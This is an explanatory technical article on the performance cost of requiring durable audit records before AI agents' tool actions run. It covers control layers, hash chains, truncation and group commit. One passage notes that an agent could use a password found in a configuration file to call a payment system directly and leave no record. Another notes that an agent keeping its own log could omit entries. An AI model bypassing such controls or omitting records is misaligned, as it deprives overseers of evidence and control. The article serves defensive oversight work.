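# The throughput cost of recording every AI agent action before it runs

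## Agent actions, audit records and the rule that the record comes first

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts on other systems by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an e-mail or move money. Companies that deploy agents often put a control layer between the agent and its tools. This layer checks each action against a written policy and stores an audit record of the agent, the action it requested, the policy applied and the decision. If a customer or a regulator later asks who authorised a payment, the company checks these records.

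Some control layers also let an action run only once its audit record is safely in storage, and refuse the action when they cannot store the record. This record-first rule prevents a gap in the audit evidence, but it makes every action wait for a disk write. The wait hardly matters for one agent doing a few things a minute, but when a company runs thousands of agents against one log, it may limit how much they can do and tempt somebody to switch the rule off.

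### A 450-dollar refund

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to issue refunds and asks to pay out 450 dollars. The paper tests Oathpost, a governance product for agents, whose design shows the path such a request takes.

The request goes first to the enforcement point, the component that can run or refuse the action. In Oathpost this is a client library wrapped around the tool function. The library holds the refund and requests a ruling from a separate service, the decision point. The decision point checks that its copy of the policy is current, reads counters such as how often the agent has repeated the call, looks up the refund tool in a registry, and runs the policy through two engines that must agree on every rule. It then checks for an operator's stop flag on the agent or the tool, for any human approval the refund needs, and for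 room in the budget. The ruling is allow, deny, or wait for a human.

The decision point then writes a record to a database. The record holds the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier unique to the call. The decision point builds its reply only after the database confirms the write. If any step fails, it returns an error with no decision.

Data that a program writes usually sits in memory before the operating system moves it to disk, and a crash before then can destroy it. A *flush* forces the data onto stable storage and waits for the device to report that it has arrived. On most systems, programs do this by calling fsync. A record is *durable* if it would survive the crashes that the system's designers planned for. This protection is limited, since a record on a single disk would survive a restart but not a fire. To *acknowledge* the record is to confirm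 to the caller that it exists, and this acknowledgement releases the 450 dollars.

### What a crash leaves behind

Suppose the decision point allows the refund and the agent pays it before anything is logged. If the machine then crashes before writing the record, the customer will have the 450 dollars but the log will have no entry. The payment provider will still have a record of the transfer, but it will not show which agent requested it, which policy applied or on whose authority the agent acted. After the restart, nothing will prompt anyone to investigate, because the only trace of the unfinished logging was in the memory that the crash wiped.

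If the system instead makes the record durable first, then crashes before the payment, the log has an "allow" entry for a refund that no customer received. Somebody has to sort out that error too, but they can start with an identifier, an amount and a payment provider to ask. The log would look exactly the same if the crash came after the payment order had left but before any confirmation returned.

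A crash can happen between recording an action and running it, whichever comes first, so the order determines which error the crash can cause. Recording first can leave an entry for an action that never ran, which people can investigate, whereas acting first can leave an action with no entry, which people would not know to look for. For a refund, recording first seems much better, since the company can pay the 450 dollars one day late. It looks like a worse choice for an action such as an emergency shutdown, where the delay itself does damage, and this is the main argument for letting some actions run unrecorded.

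A system can also record an action before it runs and still end up with the missing entry. In Shaw's version, the decision point records the refund and allows the agent to proceed. A moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes, including the refund record, which was not yet durable. Databases offer this behaviour as a setting called asynchronous commit, and Shaw reproduced the loss by switching it on.

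### The rule, stated exactly

For an action *a*, let start(*a*) be the moment it begins, and let durable(*a*) be the moment the record allowing it becomes durable, with durable(*a*) infinite if that never happens. The rule is then:

ran(*a*) ⇒ durable(*a*) < start(*a*)

The rule means that if an action ran, a durable record of it existed beforehand. This depends on two components. The decision point must not acknowledge a record until the flush has finished, and the enforcement point must not run anything without that acknowledgement. Shaw tests the two requirements separately. For the decision point, every decision that a client received must appear in the log exactly once, with the same outcome. For the client, a call under the strict setting may run only after the client has received an "allow".

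The strict setting matters when a refund request arrives while the database is down. A *fail-closed* enforcement point refuses the refund, while a *fail-open* one pays it. Only fail-closed behaviour satisfies the rule that the record comes first. Oathpost supports both. In fail-open mode, its library first flushes a "gap marker" to a local file, a note that the call ran without a decision. Oathpost ships with fail-open as the default, so the rule does not hold at a company that never changed the setting.

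Under the rule, if the log holds no entry for a refund, the agent did not make it. A durable record does not prove that the refund went out, however, and Shaw advises auditors to read an entry only as "this was decided and recorded".

That inference is useful, but it depends on coverage, because the rule applies only to actions that pass through the enforcement point. An agent that finds the payment system's password in a configuration file can call the payment system directly, and no record will exist however carefully the decision point flushes its records. Shaw assumes full coverage and leaves measuring it to other work, such as guardscope, a tool by Toyoda and colleagues that compares what agents did, as observed from the operating system kernel, with what the control checked.

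### How long the refund waits

*Latency* is the time between the enforcement point's request and the decision point's response, which is how long the refund waits. *Throughput* is the number of these responses per second. One can change without the other. If storing a record takes 10 milliseconds and the system stores one at a time, it can store at most 100 records a second. If it can store twenty records in one 10-millisecond flush, the limit rises to 2,000 a second, but each refund still waits at least 10 milliseconds.

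Averages hide slow requests, so engineers also quote *p99 latency*, the delay that 99 of every 100 requests do not exceed. If 99 refunds out of 100 get their answer within 60 milliseconds and the last takes two seconds, the p99 is 60 milliseconds. If one call in 100 is slow and slow calls occur independently, an agent that makes 100 calls during a task has about a 63% chance of meeting at least one slow call. Shaw's headline figure is a median throughput of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation on a laptop, with p99 latency held to 500 milliseconds.

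### Existing, unaltered, complete, read

People who call an audit log trustworthy may mean any of four things, and a log can have some of them without the others.

The plainest is that a given record exists. The record-first rule secures this for each action that ran through the enforcement point.

Another is that nobody has altered the record since. The usual tool here is a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, such that any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. Each record in the chain stores a hash that covers both its own content and the hash of the record before it:

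h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1) ‖ record(i) )

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits the refund from 450 dollars to 45, that record's hash and every later hash stop matching. The record-first rule does not help detect such edits, because a system can follow it while writing to a plain text file with no hashes, which anyone with access can edit.

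The confusion does the most harm with completeness, meaning that no record is missing, because a hash chain appears to guarantee it but does so only for the middle of the log. Removing an entry there breaks the links. If the newest records are cut off, however, every remaining link is still correct, so the shorter chain passes verification. Cryptographers call this the truncation attack, but a database crash that loses the last few seconds of writes has the same effect without an attacker.

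Detecting such a loss requires evidence from outside the log. After each test, Shaw compared the chain with the clients' own notes of the answers they had received. Signed checkpoints also help if somebody outside the operator's control holds them, but at times no checkpoint yet covered several hundred of the newest records in Shaw's exports. Even a perfect checkpoint covers only what reached the log. Shaw cites an internet draft in which Zhang says that examining the records can never settle whether some action went unrecorded.

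Last, a record can exist without anyone having read it. The 450-dollar refund can go out a few milliseconds after the record becomes durable, before any human has seen the record. The rule ensures that a reviewer can examine the evidence afterwards. Holding the refund until a person agrees is a separate mechanism, the "wait for a human" ruling. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also lists auditability and human oversight separately among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

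### What the law and the draft standards require

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including logging, on "high-risk" systems. The first paragraph of the article on logging, shown on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that such systems technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The rest of the article, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page gives in full, says the logs are for identifying risks, monitoring the product once it is on the market and monitoring its operation. For remote biometric identification, it also sets minimum contents for the logs, including the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the result. As worded, the article doesn't require a record to come before the action, so a log entry could be written after a refund is issued.

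The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the Parliament and the Council postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

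The order of recording and acting does appear in work around the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, but that work is at an early stage. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a session on the subject, gives its longest slot to discussing a proposed charter, and no working group existed as of November 2026. The work so far consists of individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months.

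The most relevant of them is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format. Its first revision, from March 2026, had no rule about whether the record or the action came first. In the August revision, Sharif conceded that a log written entirely after the fact could conform to the format while giving no evidence that a policy check had prevented anything. That revision therefore adds a mandatory field stating whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Denied decisions, denied delegations and decisions escalated to a human must have a "before" record. In systems that are high-risk under Annex III, every action that changes external state, moves money or delegates work to another agent must also have one, followed by a second record of the outcome. The draft also recommends that a component other than the agent write the log, except at the two lowest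 levels of trust, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave things out.

By November 2026 the draft had reached revision 11. According to Shaw, that revision requires a prior record for denied and high-risk actions and adds signed statements of completeness. The August text leaves one gap that matters for the refund. Its section on pre-execution recording uses the time the recorder wrote the entry and doesn't require the entry to be flushed, so a record still in memory could count as "before". A separate draft by Gruszka has a stricter but narrower rule that the system must durably mark a human approval as used before it releases the "allow".

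A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside Annex III. In that case, Article 12 would not apply to it, and the August text of Sharif's draft would let an allowed refund be recorded after it was paid. An operator who applies the record-first rule to such an agent goes further than either text requires and has to justify the delay on other grounds.

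## What it costs to record one action

While the 450-dollar refund waits, the control layer evaluates the policy, builds and hashes the record, signs it in some systems, sends it to the log, appends it, flushes it and replies. These steps range from less than a microsecond (a thousandth of a millisecond) to several milliseconds.

### From the policy check to the reply

Several groups have timed parts of this path. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) gives times for a small prototype that checks a policy and logs the decision, with or without a flush. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) gives times for a system of the same name, which makes each decision durable in a signed log before the agent's step may run. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents on a personal computer, gives times for the policy check alone, and *Group Commit Self-Clocks* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru,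 2026) gives times for the flush alone. The figures below come from different machines, so adding them up would not give the delay of any real system.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the policy | 0.0009 ms | Beshane |
| Evaluate the policy | 0.01–0.02 ms | Arslan |
| Evaluate the policy | 0.2 ms on average | *AgentWall* |
| Build, hash, sign and append, without a flush | about 0.03 ms | Beshane, one thread |
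| Build and hash | about 6 ms, by subtraction | Shaw |
| Send a query to the database and get an answer | 1.1 ms | Shaw |
| Append a line to a local file, without a flush | 0.001 ms | Shaw |
| Flush | 0.036 to about 4 ms | Mandarapu and Kunkunuru; Beshane |

None of these benchmarks isolates the reply, which should take less than a full round trip.

The policy check is very quick if everything it needs is in memory, but looking up data in a separate store takes far longer. Beshane's policy was a single text-matching rule, but *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports a similar time, 0.0008 ms, for a check that includes a risk score. The same paper puts a lookup at up to 1 ms in Redis, an in-memory store, and at 1 to 5 ms in PostgreSQL, the database that Oathpost uses for its log.

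Oathpost makes several such lookups for each decision. Shaw found that at 20 decisions a second, the server took an average of 28.6 ms per decision. Writing the record took 12.9 ms of that, and the checks and everything else took nearly 16 ms.

Waiting for the flush accounts for about 2.4 ms of the 12.9 ms, since the write took 10.5 ms with asynchronous commit, which skips that wait. The write's four round trips to the database take about 4.4 ms in total. Shaw did not time the remaining 6 ms or so separately, but the code suggests that most of it goes to building and hashing the record.

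Oathpost's remaining six milliseconds is a long time for that job. Beshane's prototype does it, and adds a signature, in a small fraction of a millisecond. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), which tests a similar set of checks on agents, a hash-chained write to memory took about 0.04 to 0.06 ms. Oathpost's extra time is therefore probably due more to its Python code than to the record-first rule, and faster code could remove much of it without weakening the guarantee.

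The delay also depends on where the call is intercepted. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) compares several ways of intercepting an agent's calls, using one decision service that writes its audit record to PostgreSQL before it answers. A denied call took a median of 39.8 ms through a client library, 52.7 ms through a proxy for outgoing network traffic, and 89.3 ms through a gateway for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Denied calls never reach the tool, so the gateway's extra delay of about 50 ms over the client library came mostly from the gateway itself, not from the audit log.

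### One flush for every record

Beshane's benchmark gives the clearest comparison of recording with and without a flush. It ran the prototype in four modes on one Apple M4 Pro computer. The first mode only evaluated the policy. The second, "buffered" mode also wrote a signed record but did not flush it. The last two modes flushed every record before replying, each with a different variant of the flush call.

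Beshane ran each mode with one, four and eight threads and with prompts of 128, 2,048 and 16,384 bytes. Every combination had 20 repetitions of 1,000 measured requests, in random order. With four threads and 2,048-byte prompts, the median latency was 0.94 microseconds for the policy alone, 142 microseconds with a buffered record and 16 milliseconds with a flush. Throughput fell from 1.7 million requests a second for the policy alone to 27,193 with a buffered record and about 242 with a flush. The two kinds of flush gave nearly the same results.

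About three quarters of the 16 ms is spent waiting in a queue rather than recording the action. The prototype keeps its records in order by letting only one thread write and flush at a time, so the other threads have to wait. The median was about 4 ms with one thread and about 32 ms with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 requests a second.

Little's law, a basic result about queues, connects these numbers:

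N = X × W

Here N is the average number of requests in the system, X is the throughput and W is the average time that each request spends there. In Beshane's benchmark, each thread sends a new request only after it receives the previous answer, so N always equals the number of threads. X cannot exceed the number of flushes that the machine completes in a second, about 243. The average delay must then be N divided by X:

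- one thread: 1 / 243 s ≈ 4 ms
- four threads: 4 / 243 s ≈ 16 ms
- eight threads: 8 / 243 s ≈ 33 ms

Beshane reports medians and the law applies to averages, but the two are close here. With eight threads, a request typically waits while the prototype stores seven other records, then waits about 4 ms for its own. Adding more threads lengthens the queue without increasing throughput.

One thread completed 30,884 buffered requests a second, or one every 0.032 ms, which the table rounds to 0.03 ms. On this machine, flushing a record took more than a hundred times as long as everything else the prototype did to it.

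The benchmark's conditions are favourable in some ways. It involves no network, and its queue can never hold more than eight requests because the threads wait for earlier requests to finish before sending more. If 300 requests a second arrived regardless of how long earlier ones took, the queue would keep growing until some part of the system refused new requests.

### What a flush waits for

Many drives, especially consumer ones, report that a write is complete while the data is still in a cache inside the drive, which loses its contents if the power fails. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Explicit volatile write back cache control* page, the operating system must therefore force the data out of this cache whenever a program calls fsync. If a drive has no such cache, a flush request that carries no data completes without any work.

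*Characterizing Synchronous Writes in Stable Memory Devices* (Mingardi and Vieira, 2020) explains that a program that durably writes a few bytes has to wait for the file system to write a whole block, typically 4 kilobytes, and any changes to its bookkeeping. In the paper's tests on a hard disk and a solid-state drive, latency stayed roughly constant for small writes. With one common file system on the hard disk, it began to climb only when a single write reached 512 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Removing a few fields from the refund's audit record would therefore save almost no flush time.

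The drive makes a much larger difference. *High-Performance DBMSs with io_uring* (2025) reports that durable writes take microseconds on enterprise drives with power-loss protection, which keeps cached data safe if the power fails. On consumer drives the flush takes milliseconds, which is consistent with Beshane's 4 ms.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru measured flush times on two kinds of storage that Amazon rents out. On a network-attached volume, a typical flush took 0.90 ms, and 99% finished within 2.5 ms. On an NVMe drive (a fast solid-state drive) inside the server, a typical flush took 0.036 ms, 25 times faster. Simple arithmetic suggests that with flushes that short, Beshane's prototype could store nearly 15,000 records a second instead of 243. However, the faster drive is inside a single server, so its records may be lost if that server fails.

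Flush times also vary on a single system. *1.5 Million Messages Per Second on 3 Machines* (2026) describes a cluster running Apache Pulsar, a messaging system that flushes messages to a log. Once a minute, the software wrote out about 3 gigabytes of other data, and during those bursts the log's flushes slowed from under 1 ms to between 15 and 22 ms. The slowdown occurred even when the log had its own drive, because both drives shared parts of the Linux kernel. An operator who measures flush times on a quiet machine could easily miss these slowdowns.

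A very short flush time is also somewhat suspect, because a storage layer can confirm a flush it never carried out. Arslan warns that the virtual disk behind some of the Janus timings may have done this. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2022 test in which consumer drives from two manufacturers lost data in a power cut after confirming the flush, while drives from two others kept it. On a drive that loses confirmed data, the refund's record could vanish even if the decision point followed the record-first rule.

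### Next to the agent's own pace

An agent spends most of its time waiting for its language model, and recording an action seems to take little time by comparison. Arslan measured both times in a lending workflow with fifty invented loan applications. A model extracted the details of each application and recommended whether to approve it. If the checks in Janus allowed the loan, the agent made the payment and sent a notice.

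Arslan ran the workflow under three sets of instructions. Janus took a median of 81 to 126 ms per application to record and check actions, or 6 to 10% of the 1.2 to 1.4 seconds the model took. Janus's time covers several records per application. An application that went through all four steps took Janus 136 to 162 ms, or about 34 to 40 ms a step.

The test setup raised the figure in two ways: the workflow ran on a laptop where every flush emptied the whole drive's cache, and the agent had to reach Janus across a virtual machine boundary. Running the cases one at a time lowered it, because they never had to queue. The Janus time also leaves out the wait for a separate program that approved or refused each payment. The model's part of each case was unusually short, at little more than a second.

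The overhead takes up a smaller share of running time when the model is slower. *Persona-Execution Separation* also covers a commercial product that writes its audit records to a database, which takes a median of 6.34 ms per write. All the checks and records together took well under 0.2% of the product's running time.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues from a similar comparison that checking calls before they run is practical. It cites a median of 8.3 ms for Aegis, a firewall for tool calls, against 1 to 30 seconds for a model's response. But according to Arslan, Aegis does not hold an action until its record is durable, so the 8.3 ms leaves out the wait that the record-first rule adds.

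Coding agents better show the pace of everyday work. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In a typical step, the model produced 214 tokens (word fragments), which takes roughly five or six seconds at the median speeds in the data, 34 to 47 tokens a second. On average, a developer's request led to 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. Sending each call through Oathpost, at 28.6 ms per decision, would have added about 0.3 seconds to the request.

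Some individual calls would slow down noticeably. Zhu and colleagues saw tools that finished in milliseconds, and recording such a call could take longer than running it. The agent as a whole would hardly be slower, because tools account for a limited part of its time. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents spent up to 28.7% of their time in tools on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve a lot of web searching.

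The delay becomes a problem when many agents write to the same log. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru use a form of Little's law that allows for the time each client spends on other work between requests:

X = N / (Z + W)

Z is the time between one answer and the next request, and W is again the wait for the record. The coding agents made a call about every 24 seconds, so a thousand of them would need around 42 records a second, which Beshane's prototype could store with little queueing. Ten thousand agents would need more than 400 records a second, but the prototype can store only about 243. With X at its limit of 243, the formula gives a wait of about 17 seconds for every call, although each flush would still take only 4 ms.

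## Why a single ordered log limits throughput

Extra processors would not shorten that 17-second wait, because Beshane's prototype stores its records one at a time. Any log that keeps all its records in a single hash chain must do the same. The longer each record takes, the lower the throughput. On Shaw's laptop, Oathpost's recording time limited one customer to fewer than a hundred actions a second.

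### Appends take turns

Each record in a hash chain includes the hash of the record before it, so nobody can complete record 813 until record 812 has its hash. If two agents request refunds at the same moment, two threads may both read the hash of record 812 as the latest and each write its own record 813. The chain then has two branches, and a verifier will report an error even though nobody has tampered with the log.

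To stop two callers from using the same last hash, developers let only one append proceed at a time. *enclawed* (2026), which describes a security layer for personal AI assistants, queues its appends for this reason. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents on long tasks, sends simultaneous tool calls through a single writer. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents an authorisation gateway that adds every decision to one chain, so many appends would have to wait when the gateway is busy.

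A log built as a *Merkle tree* still needs a single order. To build the tree, a program hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers everything. *Right to History* (2026) proposes such a log for agents' actions, modelled on Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use for encryption. Each new record must take the next free place in the tree, so two writers cannot add to it independently.

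Oathpost keeps the latest hash of each chain in a database row. To append a record, the decision point:

1. locks that row;
2. checks that the record is not already in the chain;
3. gives the record the next position and computes its hash;
4. inserts the record;
5. updates the row and commits the transaction.

According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a row lock lasts until the transaction ends. Under Oathpost's normal settings, the transaction ends only after the flush, so all other appends to the chain must wait for the flush and the steps before it.

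Let *h* be the time for which each append holds the lock. If the log stores *n* records in *T* seconds, the appends hold the lock for *n* × *h* seconds in total. Only one can hold it at a time, so *n* × *h* cannot exceed *T*, and the throughput X = *n* / *T* has a ceiling:

X ≤ 1 / h

Adding threads or processors cannot raise this ceiling, because it depends only on *h*. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, derives the same limit for any part of a system that all jobs must pass through. The bottleneck is the part where each job needs the most time, and according to the chapter, speeding up any other part is futile under heavy load.

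### What one chain accepted

Shaw first timed Oathpost's append function alone, without the policy checks. One to sixteen threads wrote records of realistic size, either all to one chain or each to its own chain. The table gives medians over five repetitions. The last column shows the rate with asynchronous commit, which releases the lock without waiting for the flush.

| Writers and chains | Records per second | Median time per append | Records per second, asynchronous commit |
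|---|---|---|---|
| 1 writer, 1 chain | 56 | 15.6 ms | 70 |
| 4 writers, 1 chain | 82 | 45.7 ms | 99 |
| 16 writers, 1 chain | 77 | 196.3 ms | 96 |
| 4 writers, 4 chains | 196 | 19.9 ms | 197 |
| 16 writers, 16 chains | 215 | 71.1 ms | 215 |

A lone writer leaves the lock free while it prepares its next append, and a few more writers can append during that time. Sixteen writers on one chain achieved no higher throughput than four, and each append took about four times as long. Shaw took 77 records a second as the ceiling, which implies that each append held the lock for about 13 ms.

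Sixteen chains stored only 2.8 times as many records as one chain, so something else that the writers shared must have become the bottleneck. Asynchronous commit made no difference with sixteen chains, which rules out the flush. Shaw did not identify the cause, but Python is a plausible one. The writers were threads, and standard Python runs the code of only one thread at a time, so 4.7 ms of Python work per record would cap the total at about 215 records a second.

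For the complete decision point, Shaw sent requests at random moments, whether or not the earlier ones had finished, and raised the average rate in steps. Each step ran for five seconds of warm-up and 20 seconds of measurement. These are the medians for one customer whose calls the policy allowed:

| Requests sent per second | Decisions per second | Median latency | p99 latency | Average time per append, with the wait for the lock |
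|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.6 | 28 ms | 57 ms | 12.9 ms |
| 40 | 40.2 | 30 ms | 189 ms | 16.6 ms |
| 60 | 59.6 | 35 ms | 142 ms | 19.8 ms |
| 80 | 80.5 | 69 ms | 983 ms | 89.3 ms |
| 100 | 87.5 | 580 ms | 1,734 ms | 232.4 ms |

At 60 requests a second, the lock was busy about three quarters of the time, but this hardly delayed a typical request. At 80, one request in a hundred took about a second or longer, and the service began to refuse some requests. The headline figure of 58.5 decisions a second is the median, across five repetitions, of the highest rate each reached while keeping p99 latency within the 500 ms limit. Those rates ranged from 19.4 to 63.9, because in one repetition the p99 had already passed the limit at 40 requests a second.

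The service made 87.5 decisions a second, more than the 77 that the append benchmark seemed to allow. If the formula holds, appends in the running service kept the lock for at most about 11.4 ms on average. The benchmark's 13.0 ms is therefore only approximate, and small differences between these rates mean little.

*Bounds on Performance* combines the ceiling of 1 / *h* with the earlier formula for *N* agents that pause for *Z* seconds between calls. If *D* is the time a call takes when nobody is queueing, then:

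X ≤ min( N / (Z + D), 1 / h )

The first term limits throughput when there are few agents, and the lock limits it when there are many. The two terms are equal when *N* = (*Z* + *D*) / *h*. If each agent makes one call every 24 seconds, as in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the lock would become the limit at about 1,850 agents. Keeping p99 latency below 500 ms would allow around 1,400 agents.

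The results could be very different on another machine, because Shaw tested only one version of Oathpost, on a Windows laptop that was also doing ordinary desktop work, with the database in a virtual machine and no real network. The same laptop could write the record as one line in a local file and flush it in 0.09 ms, or 7,696 times a second. That file had no chain or check for duplicates, and it was not on the database's virtual disk. The gap is still large enough that most of the limit on throughput probably comes from Oathpost's design and little of it from the record-first rule.

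### Where the 13 milliseconds go

The 13.0 ms divides much like the write time in the running service. With asynchronous commit, sixteen writers on one chain stored 96 records a second instead of 77, so the flush took about 2.5 ms. Shaw estimated that the four round trips took about 4.5 ms. The remaining 6 ms or so was again probably client-side work. Oathpost does that work while holding the lock, so every other append to the chain has to wait for it.

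A faster disk would therefore have barely helped. Removing the flush wait raised the benchmark's ceiling by a quarter, but in the running service it raised the sustained rate only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, well within the noise. In Beshane's prototype, by contrast, the flush takes up nearly all of the 4 ms that the lock is held for each record, so a faster disk would help a great deal. Because the benefit varies this much, an operator needs to know what happens under the lock before buying hardware.

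*Bounds on Performance* describes an insurance company that wanted to replace the computers at twenty sites. After talking to the vendor, the company expected one model to improve performance by a factor of 1.5 to 2. That model's disk was about twice as fast as the old model's, but its processor was slightly slower, and the processor was the bottleneck. A short calculation predicted that the new model would perform worse than the old one under heavy load, and tests confirmed this for sites with roughly fifteen or more terminals in use.

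For Oathpost, the distance to the database matters more than the disk. If each round trip takes *d* milliseconds longer than on the laptop, the ceiling in records per second becomes:

X ≤ 1,000 / (13.0 + 4d)

If the decision point and the database are in separate data centres, *d* might be 3 ms. The four trips then add 12 ms, so each append holds the lock for about 25 ms and maximum throughput falls from 77 to about 40 records a second.

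Shaw tested much longer delays, but not that case. A proxy between the decision point and the database added the delay for 20 seconds while 30 requests a second arrived. An extra 100 ms per round trip should limit a chain to about 2.5 records a second, but clients received 1.09 decisions a second. An extra 500 ms should limit it to 0.5, but clients received 0.12. Requests that waited more than two seconds for the lock failed, which helps to explain the lower rates. The slow connection also delayed the database lookups that come before the append.

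Round trips limit other agent systems too. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) tests a system that checks an agent's transaction before committing it to PostgreSQL. With one to eight workers, the system committed 180 to 520 transactions a second, limited by network round trips and the database's own processing. With 32 workers, one configuration that checked every condition reached 1,842 a second. If every transaction had held the same lock for 13 ms, the maximum would have been about 77 a second.

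### Shortening each turn

Shaw proposes two changes that would raise the ceiling of a single chain and keep the record-first rule, but measured neither. A function inside the database could lock the row, check for duplicates, insert the record and update the latest hash in one call. This would save three network trips of 1.1 ms each, reducing *h* to about 9.7 ms and raising the ceiling to about 103 records a second. If each trip took 3 ms longer, the ceiling would be about 79 records a second instead of 40. If the same call also committed the transaction, no network trip would happen while the row was locked, so a more distant database would delay each refund without reducing the number of refunds per second.

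Oathpost could also compute the hash under the lock, release the lock, and acknowledge the record only after a flush that covers it. Several records could then share one flush, which is known as group commit. PostgreSQL supports group commit, but Oathpost gets no benefit from it within a chain because each append holds the lock until its flush finishes, so the next append can't share that flush. On the laptop, moving the flush outside the lock would raise the ceiling to about 96 records a second, the same as in the asynchronous test. It would raise the ceiling far more for Beshane's prototype, which does little else under the lock.

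Neither change necessarily removes the 6 ms of client-side work, but the record format in Janus suggests how to move most of it out of the part that must run in order. Arslan computes each link of the chain from the previous link, a short header and a hash of the record's contents. A thread can hash the contents before its turn comes, so only a short calculation has to be done in order. If Oathpost adopted this format together with the single database call, *h* might fall to one round trip plus the flush, about 3.6 ms, which would put the ceiling at about 275 records a second at best.

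Janus also keeps its records in a single chain, and it is much faster. With 256 producers sending records at once, Arslan measured 195,393 records a second, with a 99th-percentile latency of 3.06 ms. One process links the records without a database round trip for each, and many records share a flush. The virtual disk in that test may have confirmed flushes it never made, so the figure may not apply to durable records. The test still shows that records can be put in order in about 5 microseconds each.

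### One chain per agent

A company can also avoid the queue by giving each agent, or each run of an agent, its own chain. The record-first rule permits this because it requires only that an action's record is durable before the action starts, and doesn't require any order between the records of different agents. An agent that makes one call every 24 seconds would hold the lock on its own chain for about 0.05% of the time, so its calls would almost never wait for each other.

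Oathpost already has a separate chain for each customer, so Shaw could test the idea. A hundred agents, spread over four customers with a decision point each, completed 273.6 decisions a second, about 3.1 times the most that one customer completed. Latency for the slowest requests was erratic. Only three of the five repetitions had any load level with a p99 within 500 ms, and the p99 was worse at 80 and 160 requests a second than at 240, which Shaw could not explain. All four decision points were competing for the same laptop's resources.

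Adding more chains raises throughput only if the lock on the chain is the bottleneck. Beshane's prototype can spread its records over several files, but a single lock still assigns all the sequence numbers, so the extra files do not raise throughput. In Janus, a complete decision took a median of 65.90 ms with 256 requests in progress. Arslan traced most of the delay to updating the tables that the checks read, and concluded that splitting the log would remove at most a small fraction of the delay.

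Separate chains also make it easier to delete a whole chain unnoticed, since the others still verify. Shaw suggests that the system build a Merkle tree at regular intervals over the latest hash from every chain and sign the root. Anyone who keeps a copy of the signed root could then detect the later removal of any record it covers, even if the whole chain is deleted. *Agent Flight Recorder* links each root to the one before, so deleting a whole interval also leaves a visible gap. Records newer than the last root don't have this protection.

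No agent has to wait for the signing, which is also fast. Beshane built and signed a tree over 100,000 records in 97 ms, and checking that one record belonged to the tree took about 0.004 ms. However, the verifier becomes more complicated because it has to check that every expected chain exists as well as that each one is intact.

The signed roots do not restore a single order across the chains. Suppose two agents share a refund budget of 500 dollars and each pays out 450. If both write to one chain, the log shows which refund came second and so exceeded the budget. If each writes to its own chain and the system signs a root every minute, the log may show only that both refunds happened in the same minute. Timestamps can narrow this down, but the clocks on two servers may differ by more than the few milliseconds between the refunds.

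*Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) proposes a way to put events from separate organisations into one order without synchronised clocks. A fixed sorting rule can give every auditor the same sequence, but it cannot by itself prove which refund came first. A company could keep evidence of the actual order by putting agents that share a budget on the same chain, but those agents would again have to record their actions one at a time.

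## Write-ahead logging and group commit

Agents that share a chain have to take turns writing to it, but they don't have to flush on every turn. Databases have long used group commit to make many records in a single ordered log durable with one flush. They also use write-ahead logging, which determines what must be durable before a change takes effect.

### Log first, change later

A database stores its data in pages, blocks of a few kilobytes scattered over the disk. Moving 450 dollars from one account to another may change two pages, and a crash between the two writes would leave the totals wrong. The database therefore appends a description of each change to a log, and it may write a changed page to disk only when the log already holds that change durably. Every log record has a sequence number and every page carries the number of its latest change, so the rule is a comparison of two numbers:

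latest change on the page ≤ last durable log record

Another requirement protects the customer. The database confirms a transaction only when its commit record, the log entry that completes it, is durable.

Pat Helland, who describes Tandem's transaction system in Database Engineering's *Special Issue on Concurrency and Recovery* (1985), attributes the write-ahead protocol to notes that Jim Gray published in 1978. Mohan, Haderle and colleagues built a full recovery method on this protocol in *ARIES* (1992). After a crash, their method first repeats history, reapplying every logged change that the pages lack, even those of transactions that never finished. It then rolls back the unfinished transactions, so a crash during a 450-dollar transfer leaves the money in one account or the other.

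A database needs to log a change before making it only if the change could survive a crash. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fast Failure Recovery for Main-Memory DBMSs on Multicores* that some databases keep all their data in memory and never write unfinished changes to disk. Such a database can hold back its log records until the transaction commits, because a crash would erase the unlogged changes anyway.

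### An e-mail has no undo

An e-mail cannot be undone once it leaves the company's server, so its audit record must be durable before then. A database, by contrast, can change a balance in memory, crash, and restart as if the change had never happened.

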